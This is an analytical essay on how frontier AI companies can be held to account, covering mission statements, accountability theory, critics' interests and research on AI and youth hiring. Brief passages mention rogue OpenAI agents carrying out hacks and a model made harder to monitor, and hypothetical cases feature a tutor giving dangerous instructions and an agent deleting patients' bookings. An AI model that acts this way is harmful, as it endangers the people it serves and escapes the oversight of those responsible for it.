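# Holding AI companies to account: the effects of their products, their safety missions, and the limits of reputation

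## What accountability means and who is being asked to give it

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers, journalists, employees and users have argued over whom those companies should answer to, and for what. Much of the argument is about how the products affect jobs, markets and private lives, including those of people who never use them. The rest is about the companies' claims about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they exist to make advanced AI safe or beneficial for everyone, and critics want to judge them by that. Courts and regulators can force a company to answer some questions. Most other people who want answers can only think less of the company, and nobody knows in advance how much a company will change to protect its reputation.

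### The companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The five labs are OpenAI, which is run by Sam Altman and makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which is run by Dario Amodei and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

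More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which cites figures from an OpenAI press briefing on December 2. The weekly count had grown from one billion in two months, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*. Fry also said that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google.

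Anthropic has far fewer customers than OpenAI, about 40 million, but took in more money in the third quarter of 2026, about $17 billion against $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports, however, that the two have historically calculated revenue differently. In November Anthropic became the first major AI lab to go public, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) records this as the largest such sale in history. OpenAI is raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its listing until 2027.

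The technology has also spread through workplaces. In surveys by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, the share of Americans who use AI daily for work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, and the share who never do fell from 58% to 45% (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Those numbers are a year old, and the share of daily users is probably higher now, given ChatGPT's growth since then.

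### What the companies said they were for

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In April 2018 its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark (2018), who later co-founded Anthropic, told the US Congress that its goal was to ensure that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity". In the Charter it published that year, OpenAI made the same commitment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", the company wrote, using the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. It also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Outsiders could in principle check whether OpenAI kept this promise, which would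 typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

The wording has since become shorter. As a tax-exempt charity, OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission in a yearly filing, which the tax authority can use to check whether it is keeping to its purpose. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the filings from 2016 to 2024. The first said that OpenAI wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2022 version spoke of AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 filing, OpenAI removed the phrase about financial return, the word "safely" and nearly everything else, leaving one sentence that says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

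Willison reads the deletion as OpenAI freeing itself to make money. One box in a tax form is weak evidence for that, particularly as the Charter, which has passages on safety, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. It is better to compare the 2018 Charter with the five principles that Altman (2026) set out in April in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He kept the one-sentence mission and wrote that OpenAI has a responsibility to minimise harm. Euronews (2026) noted that AGI, the centre of the Charter, had become one part of a wider business. None of the five principles matches the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman instead expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects before going further, and he reserves the right to change the principles, provided the company is open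 about when and why. Critics can still hold OpenAI to that, but it is a less definite commitment.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios considered this more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit or Google's old motto "Don't be evil", and expected it could lead some investors to value the shares lower. In October 2025, OpenAI also put its business into a public benefit corporation, under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which states the mission in almost the same words.

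A *safety mission* is a company's public statement that its purpose is to make advanced AI safe or beneficial for everyone. Such statements are unusual because, while plenty of firms describe their products as good for the world, few add that the products could be disastrous. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* warns of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", but OpenAI continues to build AGI because it thinks the benefits are so large. A company that has made no such statement breaks no promise by putting profit first, but one that calls its technology dangerous and asks to be trusted to build it for everyone's sake has given outsiders a standard to judge it by. Altman seems to accept this, at least in principle. He wrote in April that "we deserve an enormous amount of scrutiny".

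### What it means to hold someone to account

In everyday speech, "accountable" is often just praise, close in meaning to "responsible" or "decent". In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which one party can hold another to account. Observers need the second concept to determine whether anyone held a particular company to account for a particular decision.

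Bovens gave a standard definition of accountability as a mechanism in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition also fits companies fairly well because he counts organisations as actors and allows the duty to be informal or even self-imposed.

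Suppose a company sells a school district an AI tutor, and the tutor gives a class dangerous instructions for a chemistry experiment. The contract requires the company to appear before the school board after any such incident. Its engineers show the board the records and explain that they had loosened a safety filter because it blocked too many harmless questions. A board member asks why nobody told the schools. The board is not satisfied with the answer, and it can cancel the contract.

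This case meets every part of the definition, and would even if the board let the contract stand. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, whether or not they follow, because that possibility separates answering for one's conduct from merely supplying information. If the company had published a frank post about the filter on its website and taken no questions, the schools would have learned the same facts without holding anyone to account. Transparency helps a forum do its work but cannot replace it. Consulting parents before launching the tutor would not count as accountability under this definition either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done.

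The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anybody but still get results, because a parliament reads their findings and can press a minister to act. A newspaper that exposes an AI company works in much the same way if customers or prosecutors act on the story. Accountability is legal when a court or regulator can enforce the outcome with orders, penalties or damages, and reputational when a company can lose only trust, customers, staff, investors or political goodwill.

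The tutor also illustrates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One engineer changed the filter, a manager approved the change, and somebody in sales forgot to pass it on. Outsiders can seldom work out who was responsible, so courts and auditors often treat the organisation as a single actor. They then don't have to identify the person at fault, but that person may also avoid being held to account.

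### Who can judge an AI company

Bovens pairs the problem of many hands with a problem of many eyes, in which an organisation faces several forums at once, each with its own criteria. Releasing a model a month early may please a lab's investors but alarm a regulator, in which case the lab cannot satisfy both.

**Customers and the public** are the largest and loosest forum. Users can leave, businesses can cancel, and voters can make AI an election issue. Bovens doubts that such relations always amount to accountability, because the public often cannot impose a sanction and is not a clearly defined body that an organisation can report to and debate with. About eleven in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing, so they have no subscription to cancel. Many people who are unhappy with AI also keep using it and want the government to act. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*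 (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their view of it worsened. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California report on an October survey of 2,980 Americans. It found that 73% of daily AI users thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, close to the 76% among people who never use it.

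**Employees and investors** have more to bargain with. Employees see what the company does before anyone outside, and a lab that loses its best researchers may fall behind. They can object internally, resign or speak out. Investors supply the money, and companies tell them things they tell nobody else. OpenAI shared its third-quarter results with investors on a call on November 10 but declined to comment on them in public. It is doubtful that investors use this access to ask about anything besides growth, and some have no vote. When Anthropic listed, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of a class of its shares that generally carries no voting rights, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google took $10 billion of them. It competes with Anthropic through Gemini but also sells it cloud computing, so it has good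 commercial reasons to want Anthropic to keep spending.

**Courts and regulators** can compel companies to answer for their conduct. Bovens calls legal accountability the most unambiguous type because it rests on detailed standards already set by statute or precedent. For AI companies, that reliance on existing law is also its weakness, because a court needs a law that covers the conduct, and much of what frontier labs do is newer than the law. Governments have often settled for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and that carry no stated penalty. On September 29, 2026, executives including Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House that endorsed outside safety audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs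 independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight.

**A company's own board** is the forum closest to the decisions. Directors can read internal documents and question or replace the chief executive. The White House accord recommends that each company name an independent board committee to oversee its safety teams and the outside audits. But Bovens describes chains of accountability in which every link except the first and last is both forum and actor, and a board is a middle link. It judges the managers and then answers to others for the company they run. It also does most of its questioning in private, so the public can rarely tell whether directors are challenging managers or deferring to them.

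### The public mood in 2026

Americans' opinion of the pace of AI barely changed during 2026, but many more came to see AI as a political priority. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in a late-September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in agreement. The two polls offered slightly different answer choices, so there could have been a small shift that they don't show. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August and 21%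 in early October. That was level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, at 61%. Eastland links the growing fear to hacks by rogue OpenAI agents and to warnings from people who had left AI companies. Few Americans want to halt AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that they would rather slow it down, and that they tended to doubt the companies would manage it responsibly by themselves. When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 21% chose the AI companies.

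## The arguments for and against special scrutiny

Any company has to obey the law and keep its customers. People who think frontier labs should answer for more than that usually point to one of three things: how much the labs' products change other people's lives, how much power the labs have, or what some of them promised. These reasons don't all apply to the same companies. For example, a lab that never claimed a safety mission may still have a billion users.

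### Answering for effects

Governments have already agreed on a version of the first argument that covers every industry. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). In the terms of that document, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every business should avoid infringing on people's human rights and should deal with any harm to them that it is involved in.
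2. This holds whatever the business's size, sector or ownership, and it goes beyond obeying national law.
3. Outsiders can't tell whether a business is doing this unless it shows them.
4. So a business should be ready to explain how it handles its effects on people, and one whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report on it formally.

The Principles apply regardless of what a company has claimed about itself. A company may take on extra commitments to human rights, but these do not offset harm it does elsewhere. The Principles also create no new legal obligations, so a company that ignores them may lose only its reputation.

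What a company should do depends on its connection with the harm. Suppose an AI system unfairly turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group. If an AI lab built and ran the system, it caused the harm and should stop. If the lab and a bank designed it together, the lab contributed, so it should end its own part and use whatever influence it has over the bank. If the bank built the system alone, on a model it bought through a reseller, the lab should still press the bank to change, and consider ending its access to the model if that fails.

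Under the Principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so a fault that affects one in ten thousand of them reaches 120,000 people. Even a rare mistake by a big lab can therefore do severe harm.

UN bodies have since applied this to AI. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a 2025 report by the UN human rights office on the companies that design and develop AI systems. A separate report that year covered organisations that buy and deploy them. Lyra Jakulevičienė, who chaired the UN's working group on business and human rights, presented it and warned that AI was "transforming our societies" and could undermine human rights without proper safeguards (ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned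 with human rights*). By June 2026 the human rights office wanted supervisory authorities to have investigative powers over companies in higher-risk settings, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

The obvious objection is that the argument applies to every successful product, since they all change strangers' lives. Refrigerators ended the trade in natural ice, and hardly anyone thinks their makers owed the ice cutters an inquiry. Defenders can reply that the Principles cover harm to human rights, which is much narrower than change. That reply excludes the ice cutters' case, but it also excludes many of the complaints people have about AI. If a local news site closes because its readers now ask a chatbot instead, nobody has clearly violated its owner's rights, and no single company caused the closure.

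The political philosopher Iris Marion Young discussed harms of this kind in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). She was writing about sweatshops, where the chain from worker to shopper is so long that everyone on it can blame someone else. In her example, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought Philippine clothing from a US importer, who dealt with an exporter, who hired a contractor, who used subcontractors, some of whom passed the sewing on to people working at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

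Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model, under which people blame a person or firm whose voluntary and informed action caused the harm. She keeps it for cases such as a boss who has workers beaten. For injustice produced by a process that many people contribute to, she proposes a social connection model. Everyone who contributes shares responsibility for changing the process, even if nobody can trace the result to their particular actions, and blaming one person does not absolve the others. Under this model, practices that everyone considers normal are also open to question, and ending the harm matters more than punishing it. Since no one can change such a process alone, people meet this responsibility by organising with others.

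The lab, the readers and the advertisers all played a part in what happened to the news site. Young would ask them to work out a better arrangement, perhaps one in which labs pay for the reporting their chatbots draw on.

A powerful company can use shared responsibility to obscure its own. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War*, a paper on American voters and the Iraq war, makes the general objection that Young's model plays down culpability. OpenAI already talks about AI risk in a way that spreads the work of managing it across society. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that society needs "AI resilience", meaning organisations and systems that can withstand the disruption AI brings. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes them comparing this to making cars safer through better roads and the enforcement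 of seat belt and traffic laws. The comparison is reasonable, but the law also required carmakers to fit seat belts.

Young has an incomplete answer. Her model supplements liability without replacing it, so sharing responsibility does not excuse anyone who did wrong. She also held that people bear more responsibility the more power they have to change the process, but admitted that she had not worked out how to divide it. A lab that decides whether its chatbot links to news sites, and on what terms, can do far more about their decline than any reader can. But the reader is also connected to the harm, so the reason to ask more of the lab is its greater power.

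### Answering for power

Keith Davis, one of the first scholars to study the power of business in society, based his theory on the idea that firms with more power have more to answer for. In economics textbooks, firms are too small to influence prices, so they have little to answer for beyond their own trading. As Garriga and Melé explain in *Corporate Social Responsibility Theories*, Davis pointed out that real firms do influence markets, and politics too. He held that the "social responsibilities of businessmen arise from the amount of social power that they have".

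He added what he called the iron law of responsibility, which holds that in the long run, those who use power in ways society considers irresponsible tend to lose it because other groups step in. This is a forecast, though people often quote it as the argument itself. It may be true, and it gives a company a selfish reason to behave, but it cannot show that the company owes anyone an explanation. It is also hard to test, because "in the long run" doesn't specify when the loss of power should happen.

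According to the Geneva-based rights group GICJ, Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned the Human Rights Council in June 2026 that power was concentrating in governments and major technology companies. She also said that innovation had outpaced the rules meant to govern it. Altman and Pachocki of OpenAI have also argued against concentrated power, writing that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed". Having taken that position, OpenAI can hardly object when people ask how much power it has.

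The economist Friedrich Hayek (1960), in *The Corporation in a Democratic Society*, thought that anyone who wants to limit corporate power should confine companies to earning a long-run return on their shareholders' capital. Once society urges managers to pursue social goals, he argued, they get to decide which goals, and that gives them "undesirable and socially dangerous powers". His argument fits the labs rather well, since a chief executive who sees himself as a steward of humanity's future might decide on humanity's behalf which countries get his best model, and believe he was doing good.

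In partial reply, Davis rejected the view that business is responsible for everything as firmly as the view that it is responsible for nothing. He wanted employees, customers and other groups to restrict corporate power much as a constitution restricts a government's. The scholars Preston and Post later defined the limits of business responsibility more exactly. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Law of Long-Run Self-Interest, or the Iron Law of Responsibility* summarizes their view as being that managers should do the firm's basic job, fix its unintended by-products, and go no further.

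Hayek's objection therefore counts against asking labs to take on grand missions, but much less against asking them questions. He worried about managers' discretion, and a manager has less of it when he has to justify a decision to people who can punish him. The power argument also applies as strongly to Google and Meta as to OpenAI, which OpenAI's critics sometimes miss.

### Answering for promises

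A safety mission is supposed to add something to all this. People who think it does reason as follows:

1. A lab tells the public that it exists to make AI safe and beneficial, and means people to believe it.
2. Some of them act on it. Researchers join, donors give, users trust the product, and lawmakers hold back from regulating.
3. Someone who deliberately gets others to rely on an assurance wrongs them by breaking it without good reason.
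4. So a lab that abandons its mission has wronged those people, and owes them an explanation and perhaps more.

The third step draws on T. M. Scanlon's moral philosophy. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that promises bind because of the assurance they give. If I knowingly lead you to expect that I will do something, and I know you want to be sure of it, I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. He thought this obligation could arise without any ritual or the word "promise". He also thought that people who lead others to expect something without promising it should take reasonable steps to prevent any loss the expectation causes, and that a timely warning can be enough.

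Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, concluded from the deletion of "safely" that OpenAI's board had "apparently abandoned its mission of safety" (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He added that the change would make it hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety. In October 2026, Turner, Scorah and Koch put the point more bluntly in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*: "We don't take OpenAI's word because OpenAI's actions keep contradicting its words." California's lawsuit against OpenAI that autumn relied on harm as well as broken trust. The attorney general's office alleged that the company had "misled and endangered the public", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

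Ebrahim's observation about the missing word also suggests the best objection to special scrutiny. A mission statement looks more like a slogan than a promise, because the company can rewrite it whenever it likes and its wording is too vague for anyone to say when the company has stopped benefiting humanity.

This objection is valid for slogans, but labs have also made statements that outsiders can check, such as the stop-competing promise in OpenAI's Charter. And rewording a mission doesn't undo the decisions people made based on the old wording. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job in 2019 because of the mission can still ask why nobody warned her that it was about to change. The Guiding Principles allow for such complaints by including "explicit or implicit promises" among the grounds for a grievance.

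The argument depends most on its second step, that someone relied on the mission. Donors to a charity plainly did. It is much harder to show that lawmakers were lenient with a lab because they believed in its mission, since they may have wanted the investment instead.

### Why people judge hypocrites harshly

People seem to react more strongly when the wrongdoer has preached, and psychologists have tested why. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposed that condemning bad behaviour signals to listeners that the speaker behaves well, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation under false pretences.

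They ran four studies. In the first, condemning a wrong made a person look morally better. In the second, condemning it did so more convincingly than simply claiming to behave well. The third compared hypocrites with liars. Participants thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music if they condemned illegal downloads than if they falsely denied making any (Association for Psychological Science, *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*). The fourth introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. ZME Science (2017) quotes Jordan as concluding that false signalling accounts for all of our dislike of hypocrites.

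These were online studies of invented individuals, and people may react differently to a company. If the results carry over, a lab that calls its rivals reckless gains more trust than one that only calls itself careful, and loses more when it turns out to be reckless too. A lab that admitted its lapses before anyone found them would lose much less. The experiments explain why people get angry at hypocrites, but whether the anger is fair depends on who was deceived and how it harmed them.

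### Two labs that do the same harm

Two hypothetical labs, Harbour and Kestrel, each sell hospitals an AI agent that manages appointments. Both skip a test to launch on time. Each agent then deletes the bookings of 3,000 patients, some of whom miss cancer scans. Harbour has told the public for years that it exists to make AI safe, and raised $200 million from donors by telling them so. Kestrel has only ever said that it makes good software.

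The patients have the same claim on both companies, because Harbour's mission doesn't make a missed scan any worse for a patient who has never heard of it. Each company should switch off the agent, restore the bookings, compensate people and explain why it skipped the test.

Harbour owes something more to other people. Its donors can ask where their money went. Engineers who accepted lower pay to work there can ask when Harbour made testing optional, and a hospital that passed over a cheaper product because it trusted Harbour may want its money back. Everyone has reason to trust Harbour's next statement about safety less.

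Suppose Harbour had run every test it promised and the agent failed anyway. Harbour would still owe the patients just as much, and its good intentions would not justify leniency. But it would have kept its word, so critics would be wrong to call it a hypocrite.

If Kestrel's agent had deleted 30,000 bookings instead, a critic who cared only about promises would still focus on Harbour, which is plainly the wrong priority. People should first question the company that caused the more severe harm, and use a company's mission to decide what else to ask.

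### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, gave the classic argument against nearly all of this. An executive works for the owners of the company, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If he spends more on a social goal than the law requires or the firm's interests justify, he is spending the owners', customers' or employees' money. In effect he taxes them and decides how to use the proceeds. Those are jobs for a government that voters can remove, and nobody elected the executive. He also has no special knowledge of how to cure inflation or poverty. The economist John Kay (2004), in *The power and the glory*, defended a similar view, that a democracy must deny companies both the right and the obligation to pursue broad social aims.

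On this view, a lab that withholds a profitable, legal model for the public's sake is making public policy with its shareholders' money, and Congress should ban the model if it is too dangerous to sell.

Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way by undemocratic means. That answer is weaker for AI than for the causes he had in mind, because the October survey showed that most of the public already agrees with advocates of regulation on the general question. Support in a poll does not, however, establish that a majority supports any particular bill.

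Friedman's argument also limits only what executives may do with the owners' money, so other people are still free to question companies. Voters can't decide which laws they want without knowing what the labs' products do, so much of this scrutiny is part of the political process that he preferred. His argument does conflict with the Guiding Principles, under which a company should avoid some harms even where the law allows them.

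Milton Friedman's view of corporate promises is closer to the critics' than his reputation suggests. He allowed that owners may want something other than profit, and that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, which its manager must then serve. Anthropic's shareholders bought into a company with a stated public benefit, and OpenAI began as a charity. Even for ordinary firms, Friedman insisted on competition "without deception or fraud". He disapproved of companies that presented self-interest as social responsibility, although he couldn't "summon much indignation" about it. By his reasoning, a lab that raised money for a safety mission has more to answer for than one that promised its investors only a return.

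Companies also face an objection from the left. *The business of business is*, a paper from Cranfield University, reports that these critics see corporate responsibility as a palliative that business uses to divert attention from enforceable regulation. Turner, Scorah and Koch have a similar worry about the White House accord, which they describe as companies policing themselves. People who hold this view can still want the labs questioned closely, provided the questions lead to law.

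### The penalty on firms that promise more

If critics go after broken promises, a lab's safest course is to promise nothing. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic might unintentionally teach the next lab to keep quiet about safety. OpenAI's shrinking mission statement fits this objection, though a wish to please investors would also explain it. Friedman warned of a related problem, that customers and employees can desert a scrupulous firm for less scrupulous ones.

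Simple algebra shows when the worry is justified. Suppose a safety mission brings a lab a benefit *G* in trust and recruits, living up to the mission costs *C*, and an accusation of hypocrisy does harm *P*. Critics accuse a lab with probability *p* if it broke its word and *q* if it kept it. A lab that promises and delivers gets *G − C − qP*, one that promises and cheats gets *G − pP*, and one that promises nothing gets zero.

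A lab does better by delivering than by cheating when *(p − q)P* is greater than *C*, so harsher criticism makes labs more honest as long as critics catch cheats more often than they accuse the innocent. A lab does better by delivering than by staying silent when *G* is greater than *C + qP*, so harsh criticism drives honest labs into silence only to the extent that critics wrongly accuse them. If *q* is close to zero, the penalty falls almost entirely on labs that broke their word. The objection is therefore much stronger against careless accusations than against accurate ones.

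Ignoring broken promises also does harm. *The function of hypocrisy norms*, a philosophical paper that builds on the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, argues that societies object to hypocrisy because they need moral signals to stay reliable. If nobody minded when labs abandoned their missions, every lab would announce one, and a researcher choosing an employer would learn nothing from a lab's mission.

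Candour can also damage a reputation, however. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied people who openly take nuanced moral positions, such as allowing that dishonesty is sometimes acceptable. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers conclude that admitting nuance is "even worse" for a person's standing than hypocrisy. A lab that said it would put safety first except when a rival was about to overtake it would probably get worse press than one that just said "safety first", even if both meant to behave identically. This gives labs a motive to promise too much, which critics can weaken by going easier on companies that state their exceptions in advance.

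The simplest remedy is to hold companies that make no promises to a decent minimum as well. Young noted that employers who want to treat workers well need the state to enforce labour standards, because less scrupulous competitors will otherwise undersell them. Applying the same rules to Harbour and Kestrel would remove most of what Kestrel gains by promising nothing.

### Critics with interests of their own

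Some of the people who scrutinise AI companies would benefit from damaging them. Elon Musk, who runs a competing lab, has accused OpenAI in court of betraying its mission. Turner, Scorah and Koch say in their article that they have worked inside a frontier lab and help AI whistleblowers, so they have a professional stake in the public's distrust of labs. Criticising AI companies can also win votes for politicians and readers for newspapers.

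A critic's motive doesn't make a claim false, and rivals and former employees are often the only outsiders who know enough about a company to make such claims. Motives have more effect on which companies get attention. A rival can tell the truth about one lab without mentioning that its own lab does the same, which gives the public a distorted picture. The best protection is to ask every lab the same questions.

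Motives also matter when readers can't check a claim. Turner, Scorah and Koch write that OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model two days after its chief scientist spoke of preventing "a race into unmonitorability", although the company's white paper describes the model as harder to monitor. Anyone can look that up, so the writers' interests hardly matter. They also present OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers as punishment for talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers deny. Readers have to decide whom to believe, so it is reasonable for them to consider who is making the claim.

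## Jobs and the economy

If AI has made it harder for young people to find office work, many companies contributed, and most of them broke no laws or promises. Jobs are therefore a hard test of the argument that labs should answer for their effects. The harm may be large, but most of the people affected can't tell that AI harmed them.

### From the model to the missing job

Suppose an insurer takes on 100 trainee claims clerks a year. A software firm sells it a program that reads each claim, checks it against the policy and drafts a decision. The program relies on a frontier lab's model, and the software firm pays the lab by the amount of text the model processes. A year later the clerks finish their work early, so the insurer hires 60 trainees instead of 100 and dismisses nobody. The other 40 people do something else or nothing, without knowing that they would otherwise have become clerks.

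The insurer has the most direct responsibility, because it chose how many clerks to hire. It could have kept training juniors, if only to have the experienced clerks it will need in ten years. US law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but not of a decision to hire fewer people. The software firm decided whether a clerk would judge every claim or only see the unusual ones, and it probably advertised the savings on staff. The lab is furthest from the decision and can't see the insurer's payroll, but it chose its prices, its advertising and how much to publish on the ways businesses use its model.

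Each of them can point to someone else. The software firm can point to the insurer, and the insurer to rivals who would undercut it if it kept 100 trainees. The lab can say that if it had refused the business, the software firm would have switched to another lab's model within a week. That is probably true, which makes it hard to blame a particular lab. If any of four labs could have supplied the model, no single one made the difference, even though the forty trainees might have been hired if none of the four had sold it.

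The UN's Guiding Principles require little of the lab here, since missing out on a vacancy doesn't clearly violate anyone's rights. Young's idea of shared responsibility fits better, but it doesn't establish who should pay.

Some employers say they are cutting jobs or hiring less because of AI. Gizmodo reports that PwC's global chairman said the accounting firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because it now had AI. Such statements are weak evidence, because a chief executive who is cutting costs has reason to blame AI rather than give a more embarrassing explanation. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) found that the first layoffs employers attributed to AI were concentrated in the sectors most exposed to it, such as finance and IT, but that AI is sometimes a pretext.

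### Young workers on American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The paper covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could speed up or do their tasks, and compares employment by age.

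They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

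The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, both in exposed jobs and in others. This pattern matches the insurer's forty missing trainees, and a count of layoffs alone would miss most of the effect.

The researchers also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. Among the youngest workers, employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to AI, but didn't fall in the same way where they mostly used it to help with their own work. The link between automation and lost employment weakened steadily with age. This is the paper's best evidence that AI has something to do with the gap, since interest rates alone wouldn't produce this pattern.

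There are several reasons to hesitate. The first version, in August 2025, met immediate criticism, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, showed that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, mostly before ChatGPT was released. They also doubted that firms would make big staffing decisions so soon because of an unproven technology. At the end of 2023, fewer than one in ten large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

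Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence began earlier. But they argue that exposed young workers were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't only a correction. They add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Both points are reasonable, but the second doesn't rule out other slow-moving causes, such as education, which the researchers take seriously.

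Jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs. In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference was about 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work it was 8 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in this sample. If employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, these smaller figures are fairer estimates of its effect. But if AI is replacing the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, it harms graduates in particular, and controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured.

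The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists call the results descriptive patterns and say they can't yet tell definitively whether AI caused them.

### France and Canada

In October 2026, France's central bank published a similar analysis, *Generative AI*, in which Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared hiring on permanent contracts across more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, such hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap was 20.8 points, compared with 3.8 points for people over 50. Hires on all types of contract in exposed jobs fell by 22.1%,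 so employers hadn't simply switched young people to temporary contracts. Permanent hires of young software developers and IT engineers fell by 42%.

Permanent contracts also ended less often. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that endings fell by 23% for young people in exposed jobs and 6% in the least exposed. Part of the drop in hiring may therefore come from fewer people leaving, which gives employers fewer posts to fill.

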